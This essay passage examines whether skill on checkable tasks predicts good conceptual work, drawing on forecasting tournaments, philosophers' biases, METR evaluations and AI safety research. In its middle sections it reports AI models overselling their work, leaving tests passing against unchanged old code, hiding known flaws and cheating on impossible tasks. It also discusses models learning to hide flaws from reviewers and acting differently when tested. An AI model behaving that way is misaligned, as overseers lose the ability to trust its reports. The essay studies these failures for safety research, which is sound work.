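The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly an attempt to find out whether forecasting skill carries over to questions nobody can check. No other study comes as close to using people's accuracy on checkable questions to choose between their answers to the rest. In 2022 Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in dangers such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. They forecast events a few years away as well as the chances of global catastrophe and human extinction by 2100. If the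 people who were most accurate about the near events agreed about 2100, that would be some reason to adopt their view.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the discussions worked. Participants first forecast alone, then joined an online group made up of either superforecasters or specialists. Organisers then merged each superforecaster group with a specialist group, and the merged groups debated the questions again before everyone submitted new forecasts. Organisers paid bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say.

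The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups differed most about AI, and four months of debate, with money offered for persuading the other side, changed hardly anyone's mind.

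The specialists were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes these risks unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement also pointed out that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusual even among the specialists who signed up.

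The Forecasting Research Institute's newest follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, scored the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants' recent scores would therefore have been almost no help in choosing between an optimist and a pessimist about 2100.

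The test was too weak to show that forecasting skill is useless for distant questions. Scores on 38 questions contain a lot of luck. If the true correlation between skill and views about risk were 0.3, and skill explained a quarter of the variation in scores, the observed correlation would be only 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 participants, the margin of error is about 2 / √169, also 0.15, so the organisers could easily have missed a real correlation.

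A correlation can also miss some kinds of transfer. If less skilled forecasters were as likely to overestimate the risks as to underestimate them, their average estimate could match that of the skilled ones. Skill would then appear only as closer agreement among the best forecasters.

Avital Morris and the institute explained that people who were very worried about a risk often gave the same short-run forecasts as people who were not. If both camps think an event has a 70% chance of happening by 2024, neither gains credibility when it happens. The organisers tried hard to find early events the camps would disagree about, but often failed.

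AI was a partial exception, because the two groups did expect different short-run results. These are the probabilities that they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
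| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour. But all four resulted from the same rapid improvement in language models, so the evidence is closer to a single result, with a ratio of perhaps 2.5 to 1.

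Even that may be weak evidence of specialist knowledge. The specialists were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, and there they were further from the truth. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. A group that just expected all technology to advance quickly would have been right about AI and wrong about carbon dioxide. Someone who correctly predicts that AI will improve fast can also be wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

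*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a less flattering explanation of the specialists' views. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and who do so more freely when no result is due soon that could embarrass them. It would also fit a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable, in which case worried and unworried participants should make similar forecasts for the near future. That belief doesn't explain the overestimate as easily, but many people assume that others think as they do, which would lead unusually worried people to overestimate how worried others are.

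A second survey found much the same thing over a shorter period. In it, 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers, predicted AI progress in 2025 before the year's results came in. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that those who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The post points out that someone can predict benchmark scores well and still expect a long wait, because they think benchmarks reveal little about the work that remains.

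The next large batch of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

### Philosophers and the order of the cases

When the institute surveyed members of the public about the risk of extinction, those who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An institute employee expected the tournament's participants to be less affected by the format, since most of them had thought about the subject before or were used to working with probabilities.

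Training does not seem to protect philosophers from being swayed by the order in which they consider moral dilemmas. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested them in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). In one pair of cases, a runaway trolley will kill five people. In the first case, a bystander can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. People who consider the push first tend to judge the switch more harshly. The order can't affect whether either action is right, so someone with a settled and well-founded view should give the same answers either way.

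Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave such pairs of short stories to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order of the stories changed the philosophers' judgements roughly as much as everyone else's. It also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers write books about. The doctrine treats harm done as a means as worse than harm that is only a side effect.

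In a 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, some participants had to wait before answering and think about other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they specialised in these issues, or who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

McGrath objected that nobody can calibrate a moral expert against independent answers, but a consistency check can detect errors without them. If an expert gives two opposite answers to the same question, at least one is wrong. The check can't show that an expert is right, though, since a person can be perfectly consistent and wrong.

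These experiments tested brief responses to a questionnaire, whereas a philosopher may spend a year on an article that colleagues will criticise before and after publication. The profession's skill may therefore lie in building and criticising arguments, which would be another case of fractionated expertise. But arguments in ethics often start from a judgement about a case, and careful reasoning from an unstable judgement can still reach a wrong conclusion. Arguments about how a hypothetical AI system would behave often start from similar judgements.

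### Louis de Branges, doubted twice

The mathematician Louis de Branges, of Purdue University, shows how the same person's record can mislead readers and later guide them well. In 1984 he announced a proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, which dated from 1916. It concerns functions of the form

f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …

that never take the same value twice inside the unit disc, the set of complex numbers less than 1 away from zero. The conjecture was that the size of each coefficient aₙ is at most n. Over nearly 70 years, mathematicians had managed to prove this only for coefficients up to a₆.

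De Branges had announced important results before, and some had been wrong, including his 1964 claim to have solved a well-known problem about invariant subspaces. His new proof was part of a book manuscript several hundred pages long, and many specialists were reluctant to spend weeks looking for the mistake they expected to find.

A few people helped anyway. Walter Gautschi, a colleague at Purdue, used a computer to test many cases of an inequality that the proof depended on. He then asked Richard Askey about the inequality, and Askey recognised it as one he and George Gasper had proved in 1976. De Branges took the proof to Leningrad, where a seminar of specialists worked through it and confirmed it. A much shorter version appeared in 1985, and nobody has seriously doubted the proof since.

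The mathematicians who expected an error in Louis de Branges's 1984 proof of the Bieberbach conjecture were reasoning sensibly from his track record, but they were wrong. Their mistake was mostly in treating their doubt as a reason not to read the proof. A 10% chance that a proof is correct is not enough to accept it, but it is enough to justify a few people reading it if the proof would settle a famous problem.

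When de Branges announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2004, he had the prestige of having solved a famous problem despite others' doubts. Anyone who judged him mainly by that success would have taken the new claim very seriously. But he had also announced other proofs that failed, and there was specific evidence against his approach. In 2000 Brian Conrey and Xian-Jin Li had published examples showing that conditions on which an earlier version relied do not hold for the function in question. De Branges kept revising his argument, but few specialists studied the revisions closely, and mathematicians never accepted any of them. The computer-checked proof of 2026 shows that the hypothesis is true, but it uses a different argument and doesn't fix his.

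So his skill didn't carry over reliably even from one part of mathematics to another, although he attacked both problems with methods from the theory he had spent his career developing. We can't tell from one mathematician's career how common this is, but his case shows how important it is to have some way to check a claim. The Leningrad seminar overturned a bad reputation in only a few months because its members could agree on whether each step followed. A seminar on a conceptual safety argument might reach a verdict just as quickly, but another seminar of equally able people might reach the opposite one.

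### Better than trusting nobody?

People may still do better by trusting proven experts than by trusting nobody, even if skill carries over imperfectly. The tournament supports this for short-run questions, on which educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the difference between the 50th and the 3rd percentile. Some of what separated the two groups, such as being comfortable with small probabilities, should matter just as much for a question about 2100.

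Simple rules are an alternative to expert judgment. The tournament's individual forecasters failed to beat two of them, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. They would be little help with something unprecedented, such as the first AI system more capable than its overseers.

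The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. A reader unsure which expert to trust may therefore do better to combine several. But as with adding reviewers, combining experts won't remove a mistake they all share.

The reply is strongest when the choice is between a proven expert and someone with no relevant skill. Reviewers of conceptual work more often have to choose between two able people who disagree, as Yudkowsky and Christiano did, and in that case the tournament gives no reason to pick the one with the better short-run score. A reviewer with a day to read the 40 pages could still use the author's record to decide where to look. The record is a fair reason to trust the author on the kinds of steps where they have had years of prompt correction, such as judging whether one claim follows from another. The author has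 had no such correction on assumptions about future systems, so the reviewer should spend most of the day on those, however well known the author is.

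## Whether AI systems' proven skill carries over to conceptual work

An AI system with a long list of correct proofs could still write a poor safety argument. It might be unable to tell which assumptions about future systems are doubtful, or it might be able to tell but carelessly leave the doubts out and present a confident argument. A record of proofs could be decent evidence about whether the system can spot doubtful assumptions, but almost no evidence about whether it will take the care to report them.

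People learn about models' ability mostly from tests in which experts score the models' judgement. Knowledge of their care and candour comes largely from researchers who gave models work that was hard to check and later found out how it had gone.

### What training on checkable answers teaches

Much of AI's recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Newsroom America notes that this is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

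Some people expect the skill to carry over anyway. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the idea that training models on a growing range of mostly checkable tasks will also improve them at tasks that can't be checked. Writing looks like an example, because models write well even though no program can check whether an essay is good.

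Bowkis and colleagues think writing is a bad example of skill carrying over from mathematics. People can usually recognise a clear paragraph, so their ratings are reliable, and developers can train a model on them directly without anything having to carry over. The same method would fail on claims about systems far more capable than today's, because raters can't judge such claims reliably.

A developer could instead train a model on a checkable task that resembles the uncheckable one. Bowkis and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model meant to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. Such designs are hard to grade, but many honesty tests already have results, so the developer trains the model to predict those results. To predict them well, the model may have to learn a lot about why AI systems behave as they do, which might help it design new experiments.

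But the training can only be as good as the tests it uses. If the existing tests mostly measure whether a model sounds honest, a model that predicts their results perfectly has learned what makes models sound honest. To find out whether it had learned anything more, the developer would have to grade the model's experimental designs, which was the original problem. McGrath's objection about moral experts therefore also applies to the developer.

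### Rating arguments about unanswerable questions

One way around the difficulty is to test models on arguments rather than conclusions. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) defines a conceptual question as one with no accessible true answer and no accepted method for settling it, but on which people can make progress by debating. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, unlike whether a chemical causes cancer.

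They argue that people who disagree about the answer can still agree about whether a particular objection is any good. If Alice proposes utilitarianism, Bob might object that it gives strange results when the amounts of happiness are infinite. His objection is sensible unless Alice has already limited the theory to finite cases, which would make it almost irrelevant. People can judge this without knowing whether utilitarianism is true.

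The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 short positions on subjects including AI safety, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Human experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, such as how central its point was, how strong the objection was, and whether its claims were correct, and then gave it an overall score.

One of the positions is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that everything she believes is true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

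One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this an overall score of 0 or close to it, because the premise is only about what somebody believes. A better critique is that the second premise contains the hidden "ought", since anyone who accepts that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true has to accept her moral beliefs too. The experts scored it between 0.95 and 1.

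Claude Opus 4 accepted the bad critique, rating its strength at 0.9 and its correctness at 1.0. The model wrote in its reasoning that the premise describes a belief, but then treated it as a moral claim anyway. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict without much reasoning, although it was also one of Opus 4's largest errors in the dataset. Showing models worked examples first made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes.

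A proof checker would not have caught this mistake, because the argument is logically valid, as both critiques acknowledge. The mistake concerns what a premise means, and an AI system could have proved any number of theorems without ever having to judge that kind of question correctly.

To compare models, Cooper and colleagues looked at pairs of critiques of the same position and counted how often a model put them in the wrong order, weighting each mistake by the gap between the two human scores. Three critiques that a human scored 0.05, 0.35 and 1 form three pairs. A model that reversed only the bottom two would have an error of 0.30 / 3 = 0.10, and one that reversed only the top two would have an error of 0.65 / 3, or about 0.22.

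By this measure, models that were better in general were also better at judging arguments, which is real evidence that skill carries over. But letting a model reason at length before answering did not typically help. Long reasoning had brought quick gains in mathematics and coding over the previous year, so it should have helped at least a little if the habits learned there were useful for philosophy. Perhaps the models had learned to reason in a way that suits problems with definite answers. However, these were 2025 models working from a simple prompt, and newer ones may benefit more from long reasoning.

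The scores may also be an imperfect measure of conceptual skill. Model-written critiques in the dataset tend to be weak, and the long ones written by the experts are almost always strong, so a model could do well by recognising the style. Cooper did most of the rating, so a high score partly reflects agreement with one philosopher's judgement. On the other hand, the team added critiques on which their best AI judges disagreed, which makes the test harder than ordinary philosophical reading. But judging a one-paragraph critique is a much smaller task than finding the missing case in 40 pages.

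### METR's hard-to-score tasks

METR (2026) included this dataset among the five tasks it used to test Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September. Two months later, the update by Kinniment and colleagues covered two kinds of work that no program can score. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers to assess. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees found none of the designs useful.

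The second result matters more for alignment research because designing an evaluation and making a safety argument require the same decisions about what a dangerous system would do, what would reveal it, and how a test might mislead. METR's researchers were also unusually good judges, because they design evaluations for a living and would have had to use the ones they approved.

Models have improved at conceptual work, however. METR rated the best designs of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though narrowly passing was evidently not enough to make a design useful. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, over the same period, the length of the checkable tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a rate equivalent to about tenfold growth in a year. Both kinds of skill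 improved, but nobody can put them on one scale to tell whether conceptual skill is catching up or falling behind.

METR included only a few tasks of this kind, so its results are weak evidence of a trend. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

Earlier, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had similarly found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating what an adversary would do. Writing a safety argument requires both, since the author has to imagine how a capable system might get around each safeguard.

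AI companies divide the work in much the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People at OpenAI still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

How well models do a task doesn't depend only on whether software can check the result. In November OpenAI published more detailed figures on its own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs. But they failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference software, which runs a finished model. People can test such code, so a lack of checks doesn't explain the failures.

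Nobody has a good explanation for why AI agents are so much stronger at some tasks than others. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several hypotheses using METR's transcripts of models at work, and found little or no support for any of them. Its author attributed this mostly to limits in the method and the data, but also became more doubtful that any simple, measurable property of a task would explain the pattern. Without such an explanation, a reviewer can't predict how well a system will do on a safety argument just from how much the argument resembles tasks in the system's track record.

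### Why scores that rise together prove little

One argument for transfer is that AI models' scores on very different tests tend to rise together, as they did on the tests in the forecasting tournament. Conceptual skill may improve along with the skills those tests measure.

AI models' scores on different skills are correlated partly because newer models are better at nearly everything, since their developers used more computing power, more data and better methods. If two scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with a model's release date, and nothing else connects them, they will still have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are correlated for the same sort of reason, because both increase with age. So when a developer raises a model's mathematics score by training it on more mathematics, we can't assume from past correlations that its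 philosophy will improve too.

Correlations also compare models with each other, not with people. The model that is best at mathematics could be the best model at judging arguments and still judge them worse than a competent philosopher, which is roughly what METR found.

The deepest problem is one of measurement. Before uncheckable work can appear in a table of correlations, somebody has to give it a score, and the score will be a human rating of its apparent quality. Call the correlation between a checkable test and those ratings a, and the correlation between the ratings and real quality b. The correlation between the checkable test and real quality must then lie between

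ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a is 0.8 and b is 0.5, that range runs from −0.12 to 0.92, so a high score on the test could be excellent evidence of good conceptual work or no evidence at all. If the ratings were much better, with b at 0.9, the range would narrow to between 0.46 and 0.98.

Researchers can measure a as precisely as they like by testing more models, but they can't measure b this way because they would need to know how good the work really is. Adding more checkable tests doesn't help them measure b either, however closely the results agree.

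### One researcher's experience with two models

In April 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described some months of giving large, difficult jobs to two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In the Redwood Research post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt complained that the models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. They did this mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard to check with a program.

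Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran so that a user could interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests all passed because they still tested the old code. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the requested change, it said it hadn't.

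Another time, models built a set of questions meant to need several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the answer to one of the steps. The model mentioned no problem when it was asked to show some of the data and produced a neat sample, but it identified the flaw immediately when asked whether it noticed any issues.

In both cases the model could find the fault but left it out of its report. A track record of successful results would reflect that ability but not the omission. Greenblatt's examples are encouraging in one way, because the model answered a plain question truthfully. But a reader of a finished paper can't easily know which question to ask.

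Greenblatt blames the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. If graders can't see when a model has skipped the hardest part of a task, a model that skips it and sounds confident will score as well as one that did the work, or better, since an honest attempt might visibly fail. Over many rounds, this would train models to appear to succeed. Greenblatt doesn't think the models were pursuing a hidden plan. The models also often seemed to be barely trying on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check, which may have a partly separate cause.

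Greenblatt thinks models are therefore improving faster at making work seem good than at doing good work. Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but its reviews could be surprisingly inaccurate about how much a project had achieved. Attempts in which the model cheated and exaggerated looked better even though they had accomplished less.

Greenblatt's account rests mainly on his own experience, supplemented by other people's reports, and has no counts or comparison group. His use of the models was unusual, since he often left them running for long periods on tasks at the limit of their abilities. People who work closely with a model on routine programming would probably see fewer of these problems. He also couldn't cleanly compare the two models. Opus 4.6 left fewer jobs badly unfinished but cheated more, and he had begun assigning harder tasks around the time it came out.

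He also warns against treating the models too much like people. He would consider a colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest. But dishonesty in a person is a sign of other traits, which may not accompany it in an AI system. A reviewer who catches a model hiding a skipped step in a programming job might therefore find it no less reliable elsewhere, and a model that reports its programming faithfully might still exaggerate in an essay.

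### Signs of improvement since April

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost entirely gone, on tasks as close to the new models' limits as his were to the old models' limits. He was fairly confident that models would stop quitting early for no good reason, and much less sure that they would stop overselling. He thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing one, a category that includes the 40-page argument.

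The year runs until April 2027, and the evidence so far is mixed. Bowkis and colleagues quote company figures for two later models on tasks that testers had made impossible. These tasks test candour, because the only right response is to report that the task can't be done. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. People rarely set impossible tasks on purpose, so these rates would greatly overstate how often models do this in everyday work. But they show that the problem persisted after the models Greenblatt had used.

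In Anthropic's August experiment, by contrast, only about 2% of the methods that agents tried involved cheating. Those agents ran a newer model, but they also worked under close supervision. A similar figure would be much harder to collect for conceptual work, because someone would first have to tell oversold arguments from good ones.

Developers may be able to train for candour more directly, and have it carry over. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported some success at this in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Advising someone on a dilemma is quite different from facing one, so something more general than a list of approved answers must have carried over. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as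 did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why.

They also trained the model directly on cases like those in the test, which improved its test score but not its performance on separate audits. This should worry anyone who plans to rely on a track record. A good score on the tasks a developer trained for can be accurate without indicating how the model behaves elsewhere, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell which kind of training produced it.

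Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic by the end of the year. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that good behaviour can carry over if the training is right, because Lindsey was describing what tends to happen in practice.

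However, neither result is about research. Misbehaving in a fictional dilemma is very different from failing to mention a weak assumption in an argument, and a model could refuse every harmful request and still be sloppy. The results also don't rule out a system that deliberately behaves better when it expects someone to check.

### Mistakes that reviewers don't see

Even if training made a system careful and candid, the system could still make honest mistakes. These might be harder to notice than overselling, because sloppy work gives a reader some reason for suspicion. Bowkis and colleagues set aside deliberate sabotage and argue that a well-meaning system's research could still mislead people.

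The argument begins with training on human approval. When reviewers reject a flawed argument, training makes that kind of flaw less common. When they miss a flaw and approve the argument, that kind of flaw stays as common as before or becomes more common. The mistakes that remain are therefore mostly ones that reviewers miss.

Suppose a system writes 1,000 arguments, of which 200 are flawed. Reviewers notice the flaws in 150 of these and reject them, but accept the other 50. The developer then trains the system on the reviewers' verdicts until only 10 arguments in 1,000 have a flaw they would notice, down from 150. The 140 arguments that make up the difference might now be sound, or perhaps only 100 are, and in the other 40 the system has just learned to make the flaw less obvious.

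| | Arguments that reviewers reject | Flawed arguments among those they accept |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15% | 5.9% |
| After training, if it corrects 140 flaws | 1% | 5.1% |
| After training, if it corrects 100 and hides 40 | 1% | 9.1% |

The system's record with reviewers improves equally in both cases, but the work people go on to rely on gets slightly better in the first and considerably worse in the second. This can happen without the system intending it, just as the typhoid doctor spread the disease with his unwashed hands without meaning to.

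The same kind of training works properly for proofs, because a proof checker rejects every flawed proof and a system that learns to pass it has learned to write correct ones. A developer could therefore use one training method for both kinds of work and end up with proofs that are really better and safety arguments that partly just look better. The system's record on proofs would be accurate, but it would mislead anyone who used it to judge the safety arguments.

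Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes unlike human ones. In their example, an agent writes a test for scheming in another model and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file name, the name reveals the test's purpose. Human researchers are unlikely to make this mistake, so human reviewers are unlikely to look for it. Less obvious leaks are also possible, because models can sometimes identify who wrote a text from clues that people don't notice.

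A reviewer who knows a human author's strengths can concentrate on the steps where that author, or anyone with the same training, might go wrong. This works badly for an AI system if it tends to make mistakes on steps that any competent person would get right. Reviewers can learn to look for these odd mistakes once they have seen a few, but each new model may make different ones. Some arguments about very capable systems could eventually rely on concepts that people can't follow at all, and then experience wouldn't help.

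The other part of the argument is that mistakes can add up across copies of one model, which share the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), data and graders. If one copy accepts a bad assumption, the others probably will too. Human researchers also share assumptions, as the physicists who believed in the aether did, but they have different teachers and rivals.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each offering evidence that the next model is safe, that all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say that a reader starts out thinking the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and that each paper is half as likely to reach a favourable result if the model is dangerous. If the papers are independent, ten favourable results multiply the odds of danger by

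(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

which leaves about a 0.1% chance that the model is dangerous. Now allow a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers would have been just as favourable about a dangerous model as about a safe one. The odds of danger are then multiplied by

0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

and the chance of danger is about 9%, some 90 times higher. All ten papers could have reported their results correctly, and writing 100 more from the same theory would hardly lower the figure.

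Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they don't measure how often it does. They acknowledge that many of today's AI errors are still fairly easy to catch. Human authors also write for approval, but a human researcher gets a few dozen reviews in a career, while a developer can train a model on many thousands of verdicts. The pressure to satisfy reviewers could therefore affect the model much more.

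More copies of the same model could cheaply review the ten papers for the mistake, but their agreement would add very little if they were likely to accept the shared theory for the same reasons the authors did. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers sometimes believed write-ups that greatly overstated what the work had achieved, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

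## How a record could be built that bears on uncheckable work

An AI system's track record would be better evidence about its safety arguments if it included work that reviewers struggled to judge at first but that somebody later judged accurately. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt considers how to test AI systems before letting them take over most safety research and strategy. Bowkis and colleagues propose some similar tests.

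Greenblatt mostly sets aside two problems that could make any such record misleading. He assumes that researchers have ruled out scheming, in which a system secretly pursues aims of its own, and have stopped systems from behaving differently when they recognise a test. If either of these large assumptions is false, a good record may show only that the system can detect when it is being observed.

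### Answers that the system hasn't seen

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which both study risks from advanced AI, have unpublished research. Greenblatt suggests giving AI systems the problems this research addressed and seeing whether they reproduce the findings or improve on them. The systems can't have memorised these findings in training, and the work is plausibly similar to the hardest research that people want AI systems to do.

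If a system independently found an objection that had taken a human team a year to find, that would be much better evidence than another theorem. But a withheld answer to a conceptual problem is only what some researchers concluded. If a system reaches a different conclusion, someone has to judge its argument to find out whether it is wrong or has noticed their mistake. This matters less in mathematics, where a correct proof is correct even if nobody expected it. For example, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best model scored six out of ten on First Proof's second set of unseen problems. For conceptual work, the test is most useful when people can recognise a good answer once they see it, such as a counterexample to a definition.

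Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing a model on research that people finished after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Testers could give the model the notes, code and meeting records from partway through a project, and compare how it continues the work with how human researchers do. Older models have earlier cutoffs, so there is more finished research to test them on, but the results might not hold for newer models.

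Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tried something like this with experimental research. Each question described two ideas for the same problem, such as two ways to get around a model's safeguards, and GPT-4.1 had to predict which had worked better. In all 1,585 test questions, at least one idea had appeared after GPT-4.1's cutoff. It was right about 52% of the time, no better than guessing, but 77% of the time after training on 6,000 older pairs.

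The trained system also got 63.6% right on a set of 35 unreleased projects, although with so few projects its true accuracy could be much higher or lower. In another test, Wen and colleagues added the names of famous AI labs to the losing ideas, and the system's accuracy barely changed. Prestige doesn't seem to have influenced it here, though it did influence most of the AI reviewers that Zhao and colleagues tested.

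Answers can be withheld from models only for a short time. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests models' research judgement against papers from January to August 2026, but four of its six models came out in 2026 and may have seen some of those papers. Testers most want to know about the newest models, which have also had the most chances to see the answers. Testers can avoid this problem by testing each model only on work that appeared after its training cutoff, but then every new model starts with almost no track record.

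Writing the questions is also expensive. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Writing them cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of experts' time, or about 18 hours per question, even though the results were already available. Questions about conceptual research would probably take longer.

### Work that somebody else can judge

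Greenblatt also suggests testing AI systems in fields that people understand better than alignment, such as string theory, on which physicists have done a great deal of work. Testers could train a model on data that leaves out the later results, let it work on the field's early problems, and have specialists assess its progress. He thinks this approach would allow the most thorough testing, but it could be much more trouble to set up than other tests, partly because later results are hard to filter out of the training data.

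A good result would show that the system can make progress while a field's basic ideas are still unclear. That is closer to alignment research than repairing programs is. It would be weaker evidence of how well the system makes strategic decisions, such as when to stop making AI systems more capable. Alignment researchers also often disagree about what counts as progress, whereas string theorists can check one another's calculations.

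Bowkis and colleagues also suggest tasks that specialists can judge but the assigned reviewer can't. For instance, a physicist might review an AI system's argument about contract law while lawyers assess it separately. The physicist is in much the same position as the reviewer with one day to read 40 pages, except that the lawyers can tell whether the argument is good. Testers can count how often the physicist approves arguments that the lawyers reject. They can also test directly whether training on approval teaches a system to hide its flaws, by training it on the physicist's verdicts and checking whether the lawyers' ratings improve too.

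The weakness of this design is that lawyers already know how to find the mistakes the physicist misses. In alignment, the worst mistakes may be ones that nobody yet knows how to find, and a system could learn to avoid mistakes that experts can find without getting better at avoiding those.

Specialists may also disagree too much to provide an answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI safety researchers to score experiment proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After discussion, and counting only strongly held opinions, agreement rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs with a large difference in score, on which they estimated agreement at 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of these pairs, and most models did little better than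 chance.

With 92 pairs, each model's figure could be off by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of models means little. More seriously, nobody ran the proposed experiments, so a model that disagreed with the researchers because it had better judgement would have lost marks.

### Forecasts

Forecasting takes judgement, and later events show whether a forecast was right. Harford points out that experts and language models are both good at giving plausible reasons for what they say, and that a forecast helps test the judgement behind those reasons. An author could attach forecasts to a safety argument, such as the probability that the next model trained by the proposed method will pass a particular honesty test.

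AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The usual comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. A forecaster who was always certain and always right would score 100, and one who always said 50% would score 50. Harford reported in October 2026 that the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

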